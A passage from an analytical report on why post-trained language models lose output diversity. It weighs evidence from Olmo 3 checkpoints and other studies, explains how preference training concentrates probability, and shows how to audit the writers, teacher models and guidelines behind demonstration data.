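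The table also covers only the trait the evaluator thought to count. The earlier classifier test can suggest others if the evaluator also runs it between stages, for instance on accepted and rejected drafts or on the SFT model's answers and the final model's. Even then, the evaluator learns only which stage lost the variety, not what in that stage caused the loss. For example, going from the base model to the SFT model changes the data, the prompt format and the number of passes over the data all at once.

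### Tracing variety through Olmo 3

Few developers publish a checkpoint from every training stage, but Olmo 3's do. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, April 2026) uses 13 of these checkpoints, each with about 7 billion parameters, from three lines of training that start from the same base model.

The Think line learns to write out its reasoning before it answers. Its SFT uses about 2.3 million examples from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. It then goes through DPO and reinforcement learning (RL) with rewards that a program can verify, for instance by running tests on generated code. The Instruct line goes through the same three stages but answers directly. Its SFT uses about 2.2 million examples from several sources, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. The six RL-Zero models are trained from the base model with RL alone,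 without SFT or DPO.

Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks, most of which had about 500 prompts, at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. They removed any written-out reasoning and measured the average distance between the answers' embeddings. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Variety left |
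|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

By the Vendi score, 16 answers from the base model amounted to about 3.4 distinct ones, and 16 from either finished line to about 1.8. The two lines ended with nearly the same variety but lost it at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this difference to the demonstrations. Demonstrations from two teachers leave the SFT model with a narrow range of answers, so DPO has little to remove, whereas broader data preserve variety that DPO then removes. They advise developers who value variety to avoid relying on only one or two teachers.

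The figures for individual tasks make this advice less convincing for a general assistant. The figures below show the average loss for each group of tasks, again as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Kind of task | Think, lost by SFT | Instruct, lost by SFT | Instruct, lost by DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (3 tasks) | 68 | 27 | 39 |
| Maths and factual questions (4) | 60 | 16 | 28 |
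| Code (3) | 69 | 48 | 27 |
| General requests, stories and contested topics (5) | 57 | 55 | 9 |

The two lines differ almost entirely because of summaries, maths, factual questions and code. On the five tasks closest to ordinary conversation, both lines lost the most variety at SFT. They lost about the same amount at that stage, and DPO removed little more from Instruct. Someone investigating a chat assistant should give these five tasks more weight than the overall average.

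RL-Zero's 93 percent shows that reinforcement learning can leave most of the variety intact. But the RL-Zero models also changed much less in other ways. They solved 50 to 61 percent of the school maths problems in GSM8K, compared with 56 percent for the base model and 93 percent for Think. A judge model preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. Their rewards also came from automatic checks, so they provide little evidence about reinforcement learning from people's preferences.

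### Different words for the same content

Variety in vocabulary generally held steady or rose while variety in meaning fell, and the contrast was extreme on story prompts. Between the base model and the finished Think model, the lexical score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 and the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the trained models express much the same content in varied wording. Vocabulary became less varied on some tasks, including GSM8K, one of the summary tasks and the two coding tasks.

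Part of the apparent gain in vocabulary may come from training the model to stop repeating itself. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mind the Gap* that base models asked for a story often produce repetitive text. A low temperature makes such loops more likely, and a phrase repeated fifty times lowers a score that counts distinct word sequences. An evaluator can check for this effect by excluding looping answers before computing the score.

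Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether writing out the reasoning narrowed Think's answers. They supplied an empty reasoning section, which forced the model to answer immediately, and report that this did not recover variety on any task. For summaries, their figures contradict this. On Reddit posts the embedding distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, and it also rose substantially on both sets of news articles. However, the news summaries got worse. On one set, the share that a judge preferred to the reference summary fell from 98 to 50 percent. On the five conversational tasks the distance rose by less than 0.05, which supports the conclusion that the narrowness on those tasks comes from the trained weights, not the reasoning format.

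### Removing wrong answers and narrowing right ones

A base model can look diverse because it gets a maths problem wrong in several different ways, but losing those wrong answers would do no harm. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured variety on tasks with checkable answers both among all 16 answers and among only the correct ones.

On GSM8K, the embedding distance among all answers fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in the finished Think model, a drop of 0.121. Among correct answers, it fell from 0.135 to 0.050, a drop of 0.085. The second drop is 70 percent of the first, which suggests that roughly 70 percent of the lost variety was a real narrowing among correct answers and the rest came from the model making fewer mistakes.

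The same calculation for both finished lines gives 60 to 71 percent on the three maths tasks and 91 to 95 percent on IFEval, a set of instructions with checkable constraints. For programming, it gives 62 to 65 percent on MBPP, but the Instruct model's figure on HumanEval is only about 10 percent. Karouzos and colleagues quote 57 to 64 percent for maths, 83 percent for IFEval and 38 percent for MBPP. Their tabulated values do not support the MBPP figure.

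These shares may be too low where the base model is weak. Variety among correct answers can only be measured on problems with at least two of them, so a weak model is measured mostly on easier problems, which tend to have one standard solution. On HumanEval, only 18 percent of the base model's answers were correct. It might have shown more variety on the harder problems if it had been able to solve them.

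Narrowing among right answers also reduces the benefit of majority voting. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's GSM8K accuracy from 56 percent to 80 percent, but it added only 0.4 points to Think's 93 percent. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, majority voting made nearly every model worse because it selected the misconception.

Open-ended requests have no answer key, so a judge has to assess the quality of the responses. The judge model preferred stories from the finished models in both lines to the base model's in more than 97 percent of comparisons, which suggests that some of the lost variety was bad writing. Karouzos and colleagues cite *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) as finding that preference-tuned models keep more variety among high-quality outputs. A comparison between stages should therefore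 apply the same quality threshold to each model. The threshold matters less for a shared feature such as a closing offer, since good answers can end with or without one.

### What the Olmo comparison cannot settle

The Instruct line's SFT started not from the base model but from the Think line's SFT model, which had already lost 62 percent of its variety. The 38 percent loss is therefore the net result of two rounds of SFT, the second of which restored some of the variety the first had removed. On the five conversational tasks, the second round restored almost none. This could mean that broader data do not help on those tasks, or that variety is hard to restore once a model has lost it.

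The data differ in more than the number of teachers, since the Instruct examples also leave out the reasoning and include calls to external functions. More than one of their source models comes from OpenAI, so the Instruct data may be less broad than the number of models suggests. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) tested the breadth explanation more directly and found that training on model-written data from diverse sources can preserve variety. The Olmo comparison is consistent with that finding but cannot isolate the effect of breadth.

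Karouzos and colleagues also did not report how varied the demonstrations were, which is the second row of the accounting. Without that figure, a drop in variety at SFT could mean that the model failed to reproduce its teachers' variety or that it accurately reproduced teachers whose answers varied little. Both of the Think line's teachers are public, so anyone with enough computing power could sample each of them 16 times on the test prompts. If answers drawn from the two were as similar to each other as the SFT model's answers, the drop would not be due to a failure of imitation.

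Sampling at a temperature of 0.6 adds another uncertainty, because answers that a model would still give at temperature 1 can disappear from the sample. The percentages therefore reflect both training and the sampling settings. They also measure only the variety among answers to the same prompt, not whether the model's answers about wine stains and tax returns share a voice.

### Earlier attempts to assign the blame

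Before 2026, preference training was the most commonly suspected cause of the lost variety. An early exception is *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 blog post about OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which gave nearly the same reply every time to questions such as "are bugs real". The post's first explanation was that the model had overfitted to a pattern in its instruction data, perhaps a stock way of handling controversial questions without offending anyone. After further experiments, its author no longer found this explanation sufficient.

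Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic comparison in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They used the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA base model and studied two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and following instructions. For summarising, they trained the models themselves on about 120,000 posts with summaries and 64,000 human comparisons. For instruction following, they used existing models whose training demonstrations came from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. They sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts at temperature 1 and measured how much the answers varied in wording, meaning and logical content.

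Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF substantially reduced the variety among answers to the same prompt, compared with SFT. They also compared answers across prompts, taking one from each. RLHF made these more alike on some measures, though the effect was smaller. Of the studies here that compare training stages, this one comes closest to measuring a voice, but it cannot identify the habits that make the answers alike.

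Because the comparison is between SFT and RLHF, it leaves open how much variety SFT had already removed. An SFT model can be more varied than the RLHF model trained from it and still be much less varied than its base model or the writers it was trained on. Later work has nevertheless sometimes treated the comparison as evidence that SFT does not reduce variety. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, by Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, cites it among its evidence that the repetitive wording and structure of RLHF and DPO models does not occur in SFT models. The paper illustrates this repetition with three stories about a doctor and a relative, all with a heroine called Dr. Amelia.

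In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) measured variety after each training stage for a series of models in a controlled set-up. They separated variety in next-token predictions from variety in finished answers, and found that SFT and reward-based training affected the two differently. A model that spreads its probability across "big", "large" and "huge" at every turn may still tell the same story each time. Another may spread its probability only at the first word, then write a completely different story for each choice. An evaluator who tracks only token entropy could therefore attribute uniform answers to the wrong stage.

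Peeperkorn and colleagues did include the base model. They took 53 story prompts from Reddit, each with at least 50 human responses, and generated 50 stories per prompt at temperature 1 and a top-p of 0.95. In two earlier generations of Olmo models, variety fell after both SFT and DPO, and RL with verifiable rewards had little further effect. DPO caused by far the largest loss of variety on the measures that compare the models' stories with human ones, such as the share of human stories close to a generated one in the embedding space.

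In the Olmo 3 results, by contrast, SFT accounts for far more of the loss than DPO on prompts from the same Reddit collection. SFT removed 49 percent of the base model's variety in the Instruct line and 56 percent in Think, whereas DPO removed 9 and 6 percent. The two studies used different models, training data, temperatures and measures of variety. They also differed in how the stories began, which may matter as much. Peeperkorn and colleagues started every story with the first 20 tokens of a different human-written one, because base models otherwise often failed to write stories at all. They acknowledge that this adds variety. It also means that the model doesn't choose the opening, so if SFT mainly narrows how stories begin, they would have missed much of the effect.

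They also found that the same trained model usually wrote less varied stories when prompted in the chat template that assistants use, a fixed set of markers around each message, than when it continued a text. An evaluator can easily mistake this narrowing for an effect of training. A base model has no template, so a comparison that gives it plain text and gives the SFT model chat messages changes both the format and the weights. Testing the SFT model both ways shows how much the format contributes.

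The results of these studies differ too much to support a general rule about which stage is responsible, but they all indicate that preference training can remove variety that remains after SFT.

### Why preference training concentrates probability

Without a penalty, reinforcement learning can maximize reward by giving all the probability to the single answer with the highest reward, as *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) notes. RLHF's penalty β restrains this but, as explained earlier, the optimum still multiplies the odds of one answer over another by exp(reward lead / β). With β at 0.05, the value Kirk and colleagues used, a reward lead of just 0.086 for answers with a closing offer would raise their share of the invented assistant's answers from 57 percent to 88 percent.

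Such leads can come from mild preferences. A reward model learns from judges' choices between pairs of answers, and in the usual formulation the difference between two rewards equals the log-odds that a judge prefers the first answer. If 60 percent of judges prefer the version with an offer, its lead is log(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41. Suppose the SFT model produces both versions equally often. With β at 1, the optimal model would include the offer 60 percent of the time, matching the judges. With β at 0.05, the odds grow by a factor of about 3,300, and the offer appears in 99.97 percent of answers, although 40 percent of judges preferred the version without it. Training normally stops well short of the optimum, so the actual shift is smaller but in the same direction.

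This mechanism is particularly effective at producing a voice because some stylistic preferences can apply to nearly every prompt. A preference for closing offers, bulleted lists or a warm tone can do so, while a preference for river metaphors can only affect prompts that invite a metaphor. Wherever the reward lead is the same, the odds of the preferred style rise by the same factor. A slight preference that judges apply everywhere therefore becomes a shared feature, even if the SFT model had reproduced its writers in exactly the right proportions.

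DPO pursues the same objective without a separate reward model, learning directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The factor exp(reward lead / β) is enough to explain its effect, though Karouzos and colleagues explain it by calling DPO's reverse KL term mode-seeking.

The share of a released assistant's uniformity that comes from training after SFT therefore varies from case to case. In the invented example, preference training accounts for 40 percent of the rise in log-odds. In the Instruct line of Olmo 3, DPO and RL account for 42 percent of the variety lost over all 15 tasks, but only about 16 percent on the five conversational ones. In the Think line, the effects of DPO and RL cancel out.

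The last two figures probably understate the influence of preference training, because the teachers had themselves been trained as assistants. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a commentary, argues that so many developers train on ChatGPT's output that even models without RLHF imitate its uniformity. In a stage-by-stage comparison, a habit acquired this way first appears as a loss of variety at SFT, although it reflects the preferences of another company's judges. Counting the habit in the teacher's raw drafts shows that it was inherited, because it is already common there.

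## Checking who wrote the demonstrations

If an assistant's habits are already common in the accepted demonstrations, the simplest explanation is that too few people wrote those demonstrations. A long list of contributors does not rule this out, because a handful of people often write most of the text.

### The effective number of demonstrators

An audit needs an identifier for the person or model behind each demonstration. The auditor adds up the answer tokens from each demonstrator, divides by the total to get that demonstrator's share s, and computes

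effective number = 1 / Σ s²

The sum of squared shares is the probability that two tokens drawn at random from the dataset come from the same demonstrator. If n demonstrators contribute equally, the sum is 1/n and the effective number is n. If they contribute unequally, the effective number is less than n.

Suppose a company employs 40 writers. One writes 30 percent of the tokens, two write 15 percent each, two write 10 percent each, and the other 35 share the remaining 20 percent equally. The squared shares add up to 0.156, so the effective number of writers is 1/0.156, or about 6.4. Hiring another 35 occasional writers to share that last 20 percent would only raise the effective number from 6.40 to 6.43. Cutting each of the five busiest writers to 5 percent of the original tokens would raise it to 14.8, but the company would discard 55 percent of the text it paid for.

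The effective number of writers can depend on whether an auditor counts answers or tokens. If A and B each write half of the answers, but A's average 400 tokens and B's 100, the effective number is 2 by answers and about 1.5 by tokens. A model that exactly reproduces this mixture writes like A in half of its answers, but those answers contain 80 percent of its text. A's tokens also supply 80 percent of the terms in the training loss, which matters if the model is too small, or the training too short, to learn both writers well. An auditor should report both numbers.

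The auditor should also repeat the calculation for each kind of prompt. If ten equally productive writers each cover a different topic, the effective number of writers is 10 overall but only 1 on each topic.

The formula treats any two writers as completely different, so it overstates the diversity of a pool of people who write alike. To correct for this, one can give each pair of writers a similarity between 0 and 1, multiply it by the product of their two shares, and add up the results over all ordered pairs, including each writer paired with themselves at a similarity of 1. The effective number is then 1 divided by this total. If every pair of different writers among the 40 has a similarity of 0.5, the effective number falls from 6.4 to 1.7. The result depends heavily on how one measures similarity, so it is more useful for comparing two datasets than on its own.

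An auditor can check whether a narrow pool of writers explains a model's habit. Suppose the busiest of the 40 writers wrote 30 percent of the answers, as well as 30 percent of the tokens, and ends 95 percent of those answers with an offer of further help, while everyone else does so 20 percent of the time. The SFT model should then make the offer in 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 20 = 42.5 percent of its answers at temperature 1. If it does, the busiest writer explains the excess over 20 percent. If it makes the offer 80 percent of the time, something else has amplified the habit. The most direct test is to retrain the model with that writer's demonstrations replaced by other people's, which should bring the rate down to about 20 percent.

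### Documented pools

For InstructGPT, the assistant that preceded ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. It kept the group small so that its researchers could stay in close contact with the contractors, and chose people partly for how well their rankings of answers agreed with the researchers' own. The contractors' answers were short, averaging 38 tokens on prompts written by contractors and 88 on prompts from customers. Including validation data, the answers total about 620,000 tokens, or 15,600 per contractor if each wrote the same amount. One keen contractor could easily have written several times that. Without knowing how much each contractor wrote, we can only say that the effective number of writers was at most about 40.

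OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, had a far larger pool of contributors. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset created by more than 13,500 volunteers in 35 languages, including 69,614 messages in the assistant's role. That averages about five per volunteer, but a small number of power users contributed a significant proportion of the dataset, and some volunteers may have written no answers, since they could also write prompts or rank other people's answers. The volunteers were also less varied in background than might be expected of such a large group. Among those who answered a survey on the project's chat server, 89 percent identified as male and the median age was 26.

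Databricks, a software company, had its own employees write the roughly 15,000 demonstrations in its Dolly dataset. A single OpenAI model generated all of the about 52,000 demonstrations in Stanford's Alpaca dataset.

| Demonstrations | Who wrote them | Number of answers | Upper limit on the effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Contractors | About 13,000 | About 40 |
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | About 70,000 | 13,500, in practice far lower |
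| Dolly | Databricks employees | About 15,000 | Thousands |
| Alpaca | One teacher model | About 52,000 | 1 |
| Olmo 3 Think | Two teacher models | About 2.3 million | 2 |

The largest set in the table has one of the smallest pools of writers. Kilcher and colleagues observed in 2023 that most openly available sets came from querying language models, and the Olmo 3 recipe uses the same method on a much larger scale. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* reports that preference training in the Instruct line, where OpenAI models supplied some of the demonstrations, includes pairs of answers judged by a GPT model. In a recipe like this, one company's models can both write demonstrations and judge answers.

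A teacher model differs somewhat from a single writer, because it may have learnt from many people and, at temperature 1, may answer one prompt in several styles. When the effective number is 1, the auditor should therefore also sample the teacher repeatedly on the same prompts and measure how much its answers vary.

### How strongly models pick up a writer

A skewed pool of writers only matters if they have habits that a model can learn. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tested this on three datasets of questions or sentences written by crowd workers. They report the shares of the five most productive writers in each dataset, which put upper and lower limits on the effective number of writers, counted by examples. The upper limit assumes everyone else contributed equally, and the lower limit assumes the rest of the work was as concentrated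 as the ranking allows.

| Dataset | Writers | Largest share | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 132 | 17% | 8 to 10 |
| OpenBookQA | 84 | 24% | 9 to 12 |
| MNLI | 380 | 10% | 31 to 67 |

Geva and colleagues trained BERT-base, an early language model, to identify the writer of an example from its text alone. For the five most productive CommonsenseQA writers, it reached F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.91. (F1 combines the share of a writer's examples that the model finds with the share of its guesses that are right, and a perfect score is 1.) For MNLI, the scores were below 0.5.

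Geva and colleagues also tested the model on writers it had never seen. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was lower on questions from all five groups of new writers than on random splits of the same size, by up to 23 percentage points. The new writers might have written harder questions, so the researchers also moved 10 to 30 percent of one writer's examples into the training set, keeping its size constant. Accuracy on the rest of that writer's examples rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which difficulty alone cannot explain. Accuracy hardly changed in MNLI, the dataset with the most writers.

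These experiments show that a model can detect and use traces of individual writers, even in single sentences. They used classification tasks and an old, small model, so they do not show that a chat assistant will write like its most productive contractor. An auditor can use the same method by keeping all the demonstrations of a few writers out of training. If the SFT model predicts new answers by its training writers much better than answers by the excluded writers, it has learnt the training writers' habits as well as the task.

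The classic evidence on teacher models is *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), which studied open models trained on ChatGPT's answers. The models' style became closer to ChatGPT's as the researchers added more of these answers to the training data. Crowd workers rated the models highly because their answers were fluent, confident and well structured, but on factual questions the models did no better than their base models, and some did worse. The models also learned to avoid toxic language as ChatGPT does.

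Imitation can evidently transfer ability when the demonstrations include the working and there are millions of them, so the claim that it transfers style but little ability does not hold in general. After SFT on the written-out reasoning of two teachers, Olmo 3 solved 92 percent of the GSM8K maths problems, up from 56 percent, and the training data had negligible overlap with those problems. The Olmo results do not contradict the finding that imitation transfers style, which matters more to someone investigating a uniform assistant.

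A single teacher also tends to be more consistent than a group of people. *SCAR* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2024) compared human answers to 944 programming questions from Stack Exchange with answers by three chat models. One measure was the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words. Its standard deviation across answers was 24.2 for people, 8.1 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and 13.5 and 8.9 for two versions of Meta's Llama 2. Each question had one answer from each source, so these figures measure variation across prompts, which reflects consistency of voice more than the variety of answers to a single prompt. Short texts have higher ratios, so some of the human spread may come from differences in length. The gap was smaller on 407 general prompts, with standard deviations of 20.5 for people and between 14.2 and 16.1 for the models.

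The same study suggests why developers accept this. A coding model trained on the human-written Stack Exchange answers solved 26.6 percent of test problems at the first attempt, while one trained on GPT-3.5's answers solved 31.0 percent. On general prompts, a model trained on GPT-3.5's answers also did better in comparisons with GPT-4 than one trained on human answers. Another chat model judged those comparisons and may have favoured a familiar style, but the coding result came from running the programs.

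### Writers who use chatbots

A human pool may contain a hidden demonstrator if some writers paste in answers from a chatbot. Suppose 20 writers contribute equally, and ten of them copy all their answers from the same assistant. That assistant then supplies 50 percent of the demonstrations, the other ten writers supply 5 percent each, and the effective number of demonstrators is 3.6 instead of 20.

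Kilcher and colleagues concede that some OpenAssistant users may have entered data by automated means, despite efforts to prevent copying. The number who did is unknown. The re-examination of the hivemind study left out a pilot for this reason, which shows how severe the problem can be. Davey and colleagues compared models with people using human answers from a later OpenAssistant collection. If chatbots wrote some of those answers, the human answers probably looked more alike than they should have, and the true gap between models and people is wider.

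Light editing can have a similar effect. Li, Hua and colleagues also had the chat models rewrite the human answers while keeping their meaning. After GPT-3.5 rewrote the Stack Exchange answers, the standard deviation of their type-token ratio fell from 24.2 to 8.2, almost the same as for answers it had written from scratch. But the answers still varied as much as before in how unpredictable they were to a language model given the question, the study's measure of how unusual their content was. On the general prompts, the standard deviation of the type-token ratio fell only from 20.5 to 18.4. A contractor who asks a chatbot to polish their own answer may therefore contribute an original idea in a standard style.

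To look for demonstrations written by chatbots, an auditor can give the same prompts to the most popular chatbots of the time and check whether some writers' answers resemble a chatbot's much more than their colleagues' do. It also helps to compare these answers with ones the same people wrote under supervision or before chatbots were available. A general-purpose detector of AI text is a poor substitute because it may lead the auditor to wrongly accuse someone who naturally writes in a formal, tidy style.

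### The dispute over "delve"

ChatGPT became notorious for using "delve", and scientists who used the model apparently carried the habit into their papers. In biomedical abstracts, "delves" went from 0.21 occurrences per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024. One explanation, the best-known claim about the people behind an assistant, is that the word is more common in the English of the workers who helped to train the model, such as Nigerian English. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, trace this explanation to the Guardian journalist Alex Hern.

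Juzek and Ward identified 21 words that had spiked in the abstracts and that ChatGPT overuses, then looked them up in collections of regional English. They found that the words were not especially common in any variety. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because most of the collections have about a million words. In the abstracts from 2020, all forms of "delve" together occurred about once per million words. At a similar rate, the collection for a region that used the word twice as often as another would contain about two occurrences instead of one, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance.

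The workers' known nationalities don't support the explanation much either. Of the 19 InstructGPT contractors who answered a voluntary survey, 22 percent were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi and 17 percent American. The only African nationality was Zimbabwean, at 5 percent. OpenAI may have used other workers for ChatGPT.

The words may instead have come from preference training, because judges like them whatever country they live in. In their first test, Juzek and Ward asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the overused words. The participants showed no significant preference overall, but they tended to reject abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they had learnt to associate it with ChatGPT.

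In a larger follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) first compared the base and finished versions of a small Llama 3.2 model to find words that the finished one used more. "Nuanced", for example, went from 0.6 to 51.4 occurrences per million. They then recruited 400 people, 90 percent of them from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, and showed them pairs of abstracts with many or few such words. To avoid the backlash against "delve", they left out every abstract that contained it or any of the other 20 words from their earlier list.

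The participants chose the version with more of the words 52.4 percent of the time. By the formula given earlier, with β at 0.05, even this small preference would make the optimal model multiply the odds of the preferred version by nearly seven.

However, the evidence for the preference is weaker than it first appears. Juzek and Ward report a significant chi-square result (p < 0.01), but the test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent. They are not, because each participant gave up to 20 ratings and each pair of abstracts received about 135. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and pairs. Its estimate is 0.524 with a z-value of 33, but that z-value compares the estimate with zero instead of 0.5, the value expected from guessing. The implied standard error is 0.016, so the estimate is only about 1.5 standard errors above chance.

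The study also had no comparison group from Britain or the United States, which matters more for the regional explanation. If raters there would have chosen the same versions, the participants' variety of English doesn't explain their choices. Juzek and Ward leave open whether age, region or the task is responsible, and suggest that hurried raters might treat certain words as a sign of quality.

It is also still unclear whether such words enter through demonstrations or preferences. The finished Llama model went through both SFT and preference training, so comparing it with its base model cannot separate their effects, but the stage-by-stage count described earlier could.

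### How shared teachers make assistants alike

Two companies' assistants can converge without either company copying the other if both train on demonstrations from the same teacher model. Suppose the teacher restates the question in 90 percent of its answers, and each company's own writers do so in 20 percent. The first company takes 80 percent of its demonstrations from the teacher and the second takes 60 percent. If SFT reproduces both mixtures, the first assistant restates the question 76 percent of the time and the second 62 percent. Users of both will recognise the habit, although neither company's own writers restate the question often.

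The same thing can happen indirectly. If the second company had never used the teacher but had taken 80 percent of its demonstrations from the first company's assistant, it would end up at 65 percent. An audit that checks only the immediate teacher would list different sources for the two assistants and miss their common ancestor.

Shared teachers could therefore explain some of the similarity between models that Jiang and colleagues and Davey and colleagues measured. How much is unknown, because most companies do not publish where their demonstrations come from. The similarity could also arise because the companies pretrain on much of the same web text, which now includes a good deal of chatbot output, or because their judges have similar tastes.

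A controlled experiment could separate these explanations. A researcher would fine-tune each of two base models twice, once on answers by teacher X and once on answers by teacher Y, using the same prompts throughout. If teachers are the main cause of the resemblance, models with the same teacher should be more alike than models with the same base. An investigator who cannot retrain the models can look for arbitrary quirks they share. A shared phrase that is rare in human writing but common in one earlier assistant's answers is better evidence of a common source than a shared comparison of time to a river, which each assistant may have learnt from any poem.

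### What would clear the pool

If a model trained on demonstrations from a wide pool of writers still sounds uniform, a narrow pool is not the cause. To show this, the evaluator needs a high effective number of writers on each kind of prompt and good reason to believe that people wrote the answers themselves. The writers also have to be distinguishable, which the evaluator can test by training a classifier to identify them and trying it on their answers to new prompts. The model should have had SFT but no preference training, and the evaluator should sample it at temperature 1.

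The same classifier can then test the model directly. If the model reproduces the mixture, two answers to one prompt should follow the same writer with probability 1 divided by the effective number of writers, based on how many answers each wrote for that kind of prompt. With an effective number of 20, that is 5 percent. If the classifier assigns both answers to the same writer in 60 percent of the model's pairs, but in only about 5 percent of random pairs of held-out demonstrations, the data had the variety and SFT removed it. This rules out the pool of writers as the cause and makes the number of training passes or the loss more likely.

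OpenAssistant comes closest to a natural experiment of this kind. Kilcher and colleagues mention that users found its models less robotic and more human-sounding than commercial ones, as one would expect if a wide pool of writers helps. But this is an anecdote, the commercial models differed in many other ways, and the real width of the pool is uncertain because of the power users. Both the messages and the models are public, so researchers could measure this properly.

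A pool of varied writers can also fail the classifier test because they all adopt the same style for the job, even though they write quite differently elsewhere. Comparing their demonstrations with their own emails or forum posts would reveal this. The similarity would then more likely come from what they were told to write.

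## Checking what the writers were told

Developers often give their writers a guide to tone, length and layout. If the writers follow it, their demonstrations will share a house style, and an SFT model that reproduces its writers perfectly will reproduce that style too.

### How a rule makes different writers alike

Suppose ten writers contribute equally to a set of answers about cleaning products. With no rule about safety warnings, they include one in 10, 20, 30, 35, 40, 50, 55, 60, 70 and 80 percent of their answers, an average of 45 percent. The developer then requires a warning in every answer about chemicals. All ten writers now include one in about 90 percent of their answers and forget it in the rest.

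Before the rule, two random answers matched on this trait about half the time. With the rule, they match 82 percent of the time, the same rate as in the earlier example of writers who restate the question. This is true even if each writer still recommends a different product. The effective number of writers is still ten, so someone auditing the pool would find nothing wrong.

With the rule, an answer with a warning is also equally likely to come from any of the ten writers. Before the rule, it was eight times as likely to come from the writer who added one 80 percent of the time as from the writer who did so 10 percent of the time, and a model could use this to keep the rest of the answer in the likelier writer's style. If a guide fixes most of the traits that distinguish the writers, a model has little evidence to tell them apart, and a single answer can shift between several of their styles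 without anyone noticing.

When every writer obeys a rule, each gives only the answers it permits. If a share r of a writer's answers already complied, a compliant answer y goes from probability p(y) to p(y)/r, and all other answers drop to zero. The odds between any two compliant answers stay the same, so a writer who recommended vinegar three times as often as salt in answers with a warning still does. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one is −log r. That is 2.30 for the writer who used to give warnings 10 percent of the time and 0.22 for the one who gave them 80 percent of the time, so the rule most changes the writers who followed it least often before.

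The writers' answers stay varied in content only if the rules they were given don't restrict it. A rule to be brief removes anecdotes as well as padding, and a rule to give only verified facts removes folk remedies.

### The instructions behind three assistants

Kilcher and colleagues printed the full guidelines for OpenAssistant's volunteers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes an excerpt from the instructions for InstructGPT. That excerpt was for contractors judging the finished models' answers, so it shows what OpenAI wanted but not exactly what the demonstration writers read.

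| Trait | OpenAssistant, for writing answers | InstructGPT, for judging answers |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "Talk in a friendly and approachable manner" | Kind and respectful, like a helpful customer assistant |
| Length | "Keep replies concise", but add relevant details | "Not giving overly long or rambling answers" |
| Hedging | Warn about dangers in medicine, law and chemistry | Correct a false premise instead of calling the matter unclear |
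| Opinions | "bring up at least 2 common viewpoints", and adopt neither | Record whether an answer expresses an opinion |
| Layout | Paragraphs, line breaks and Markdown formatting | No rule in the excerpt |

Kilcher and colleagues also told their thousands of volunteers to "Be consistent in the style and tone of the assistant", which in effect meant writing as the same character.

Some of the rules lead people to write disclaimers that sound machine-written. When answering questions about medicine, law or chemistry, volunteers had to say that the assistant, as a language model, could be wrong, and that users should consult a professional before acting on its answer. If a user insisted on a personal opinion, volunteers had to explain that by default the assistant has none. Finding such disclaimers in a set of demonstrations therefore does not show that a teacher model wrote them.

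OpenAssistant also told volunteers not to paste in text from other sources, including ChatGPT, "without editing". Someone who lightly edited a ChatGPT answer arguably followed this rule, and may have brought ChatGPT's style into the dataset along with OpenAssistant's.

Writers may share more guidance than their written guide contains. OpenAI trained new contractors, answered their questions in a shared chat room and revised its instructions during the project. It also screened applicants partly by their answers to sensitive prompts. Researchers rated these answers out of 7, with a soft cutoff at 6. OpenAssistant's guidelines linked to a separate document of examples. An auditor should collect all such material, since a writer may follow a sample answer much more closely than a general rule.

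Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT's screened contractors agreed with one another in their judgments 72.6 percent of the time, while a second group from the same vendors, hired without a screening test, agreed 77.3 percent of the time. Screening therefore does not seem to explain the agreement. Shared instructions may explain it in both groups, but only a comparison with people who had no instructions could show that. Even that comparison would be evidence about how people judge answers, which may differ from how they write them.

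The most deliberate attempt at a uniform voice was LIMA, a model with 65 billion parameters. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (*LIMA*, 2023) trained it on just 1,000 demonstrations, with varied prompts but answers "stylistically aligned with each other". They wrote 200 of the answers themselves, aiming for "a uniform tone that is appropriate for a helpful AI assistant". Many of these answers acknowledge the question before answering it.

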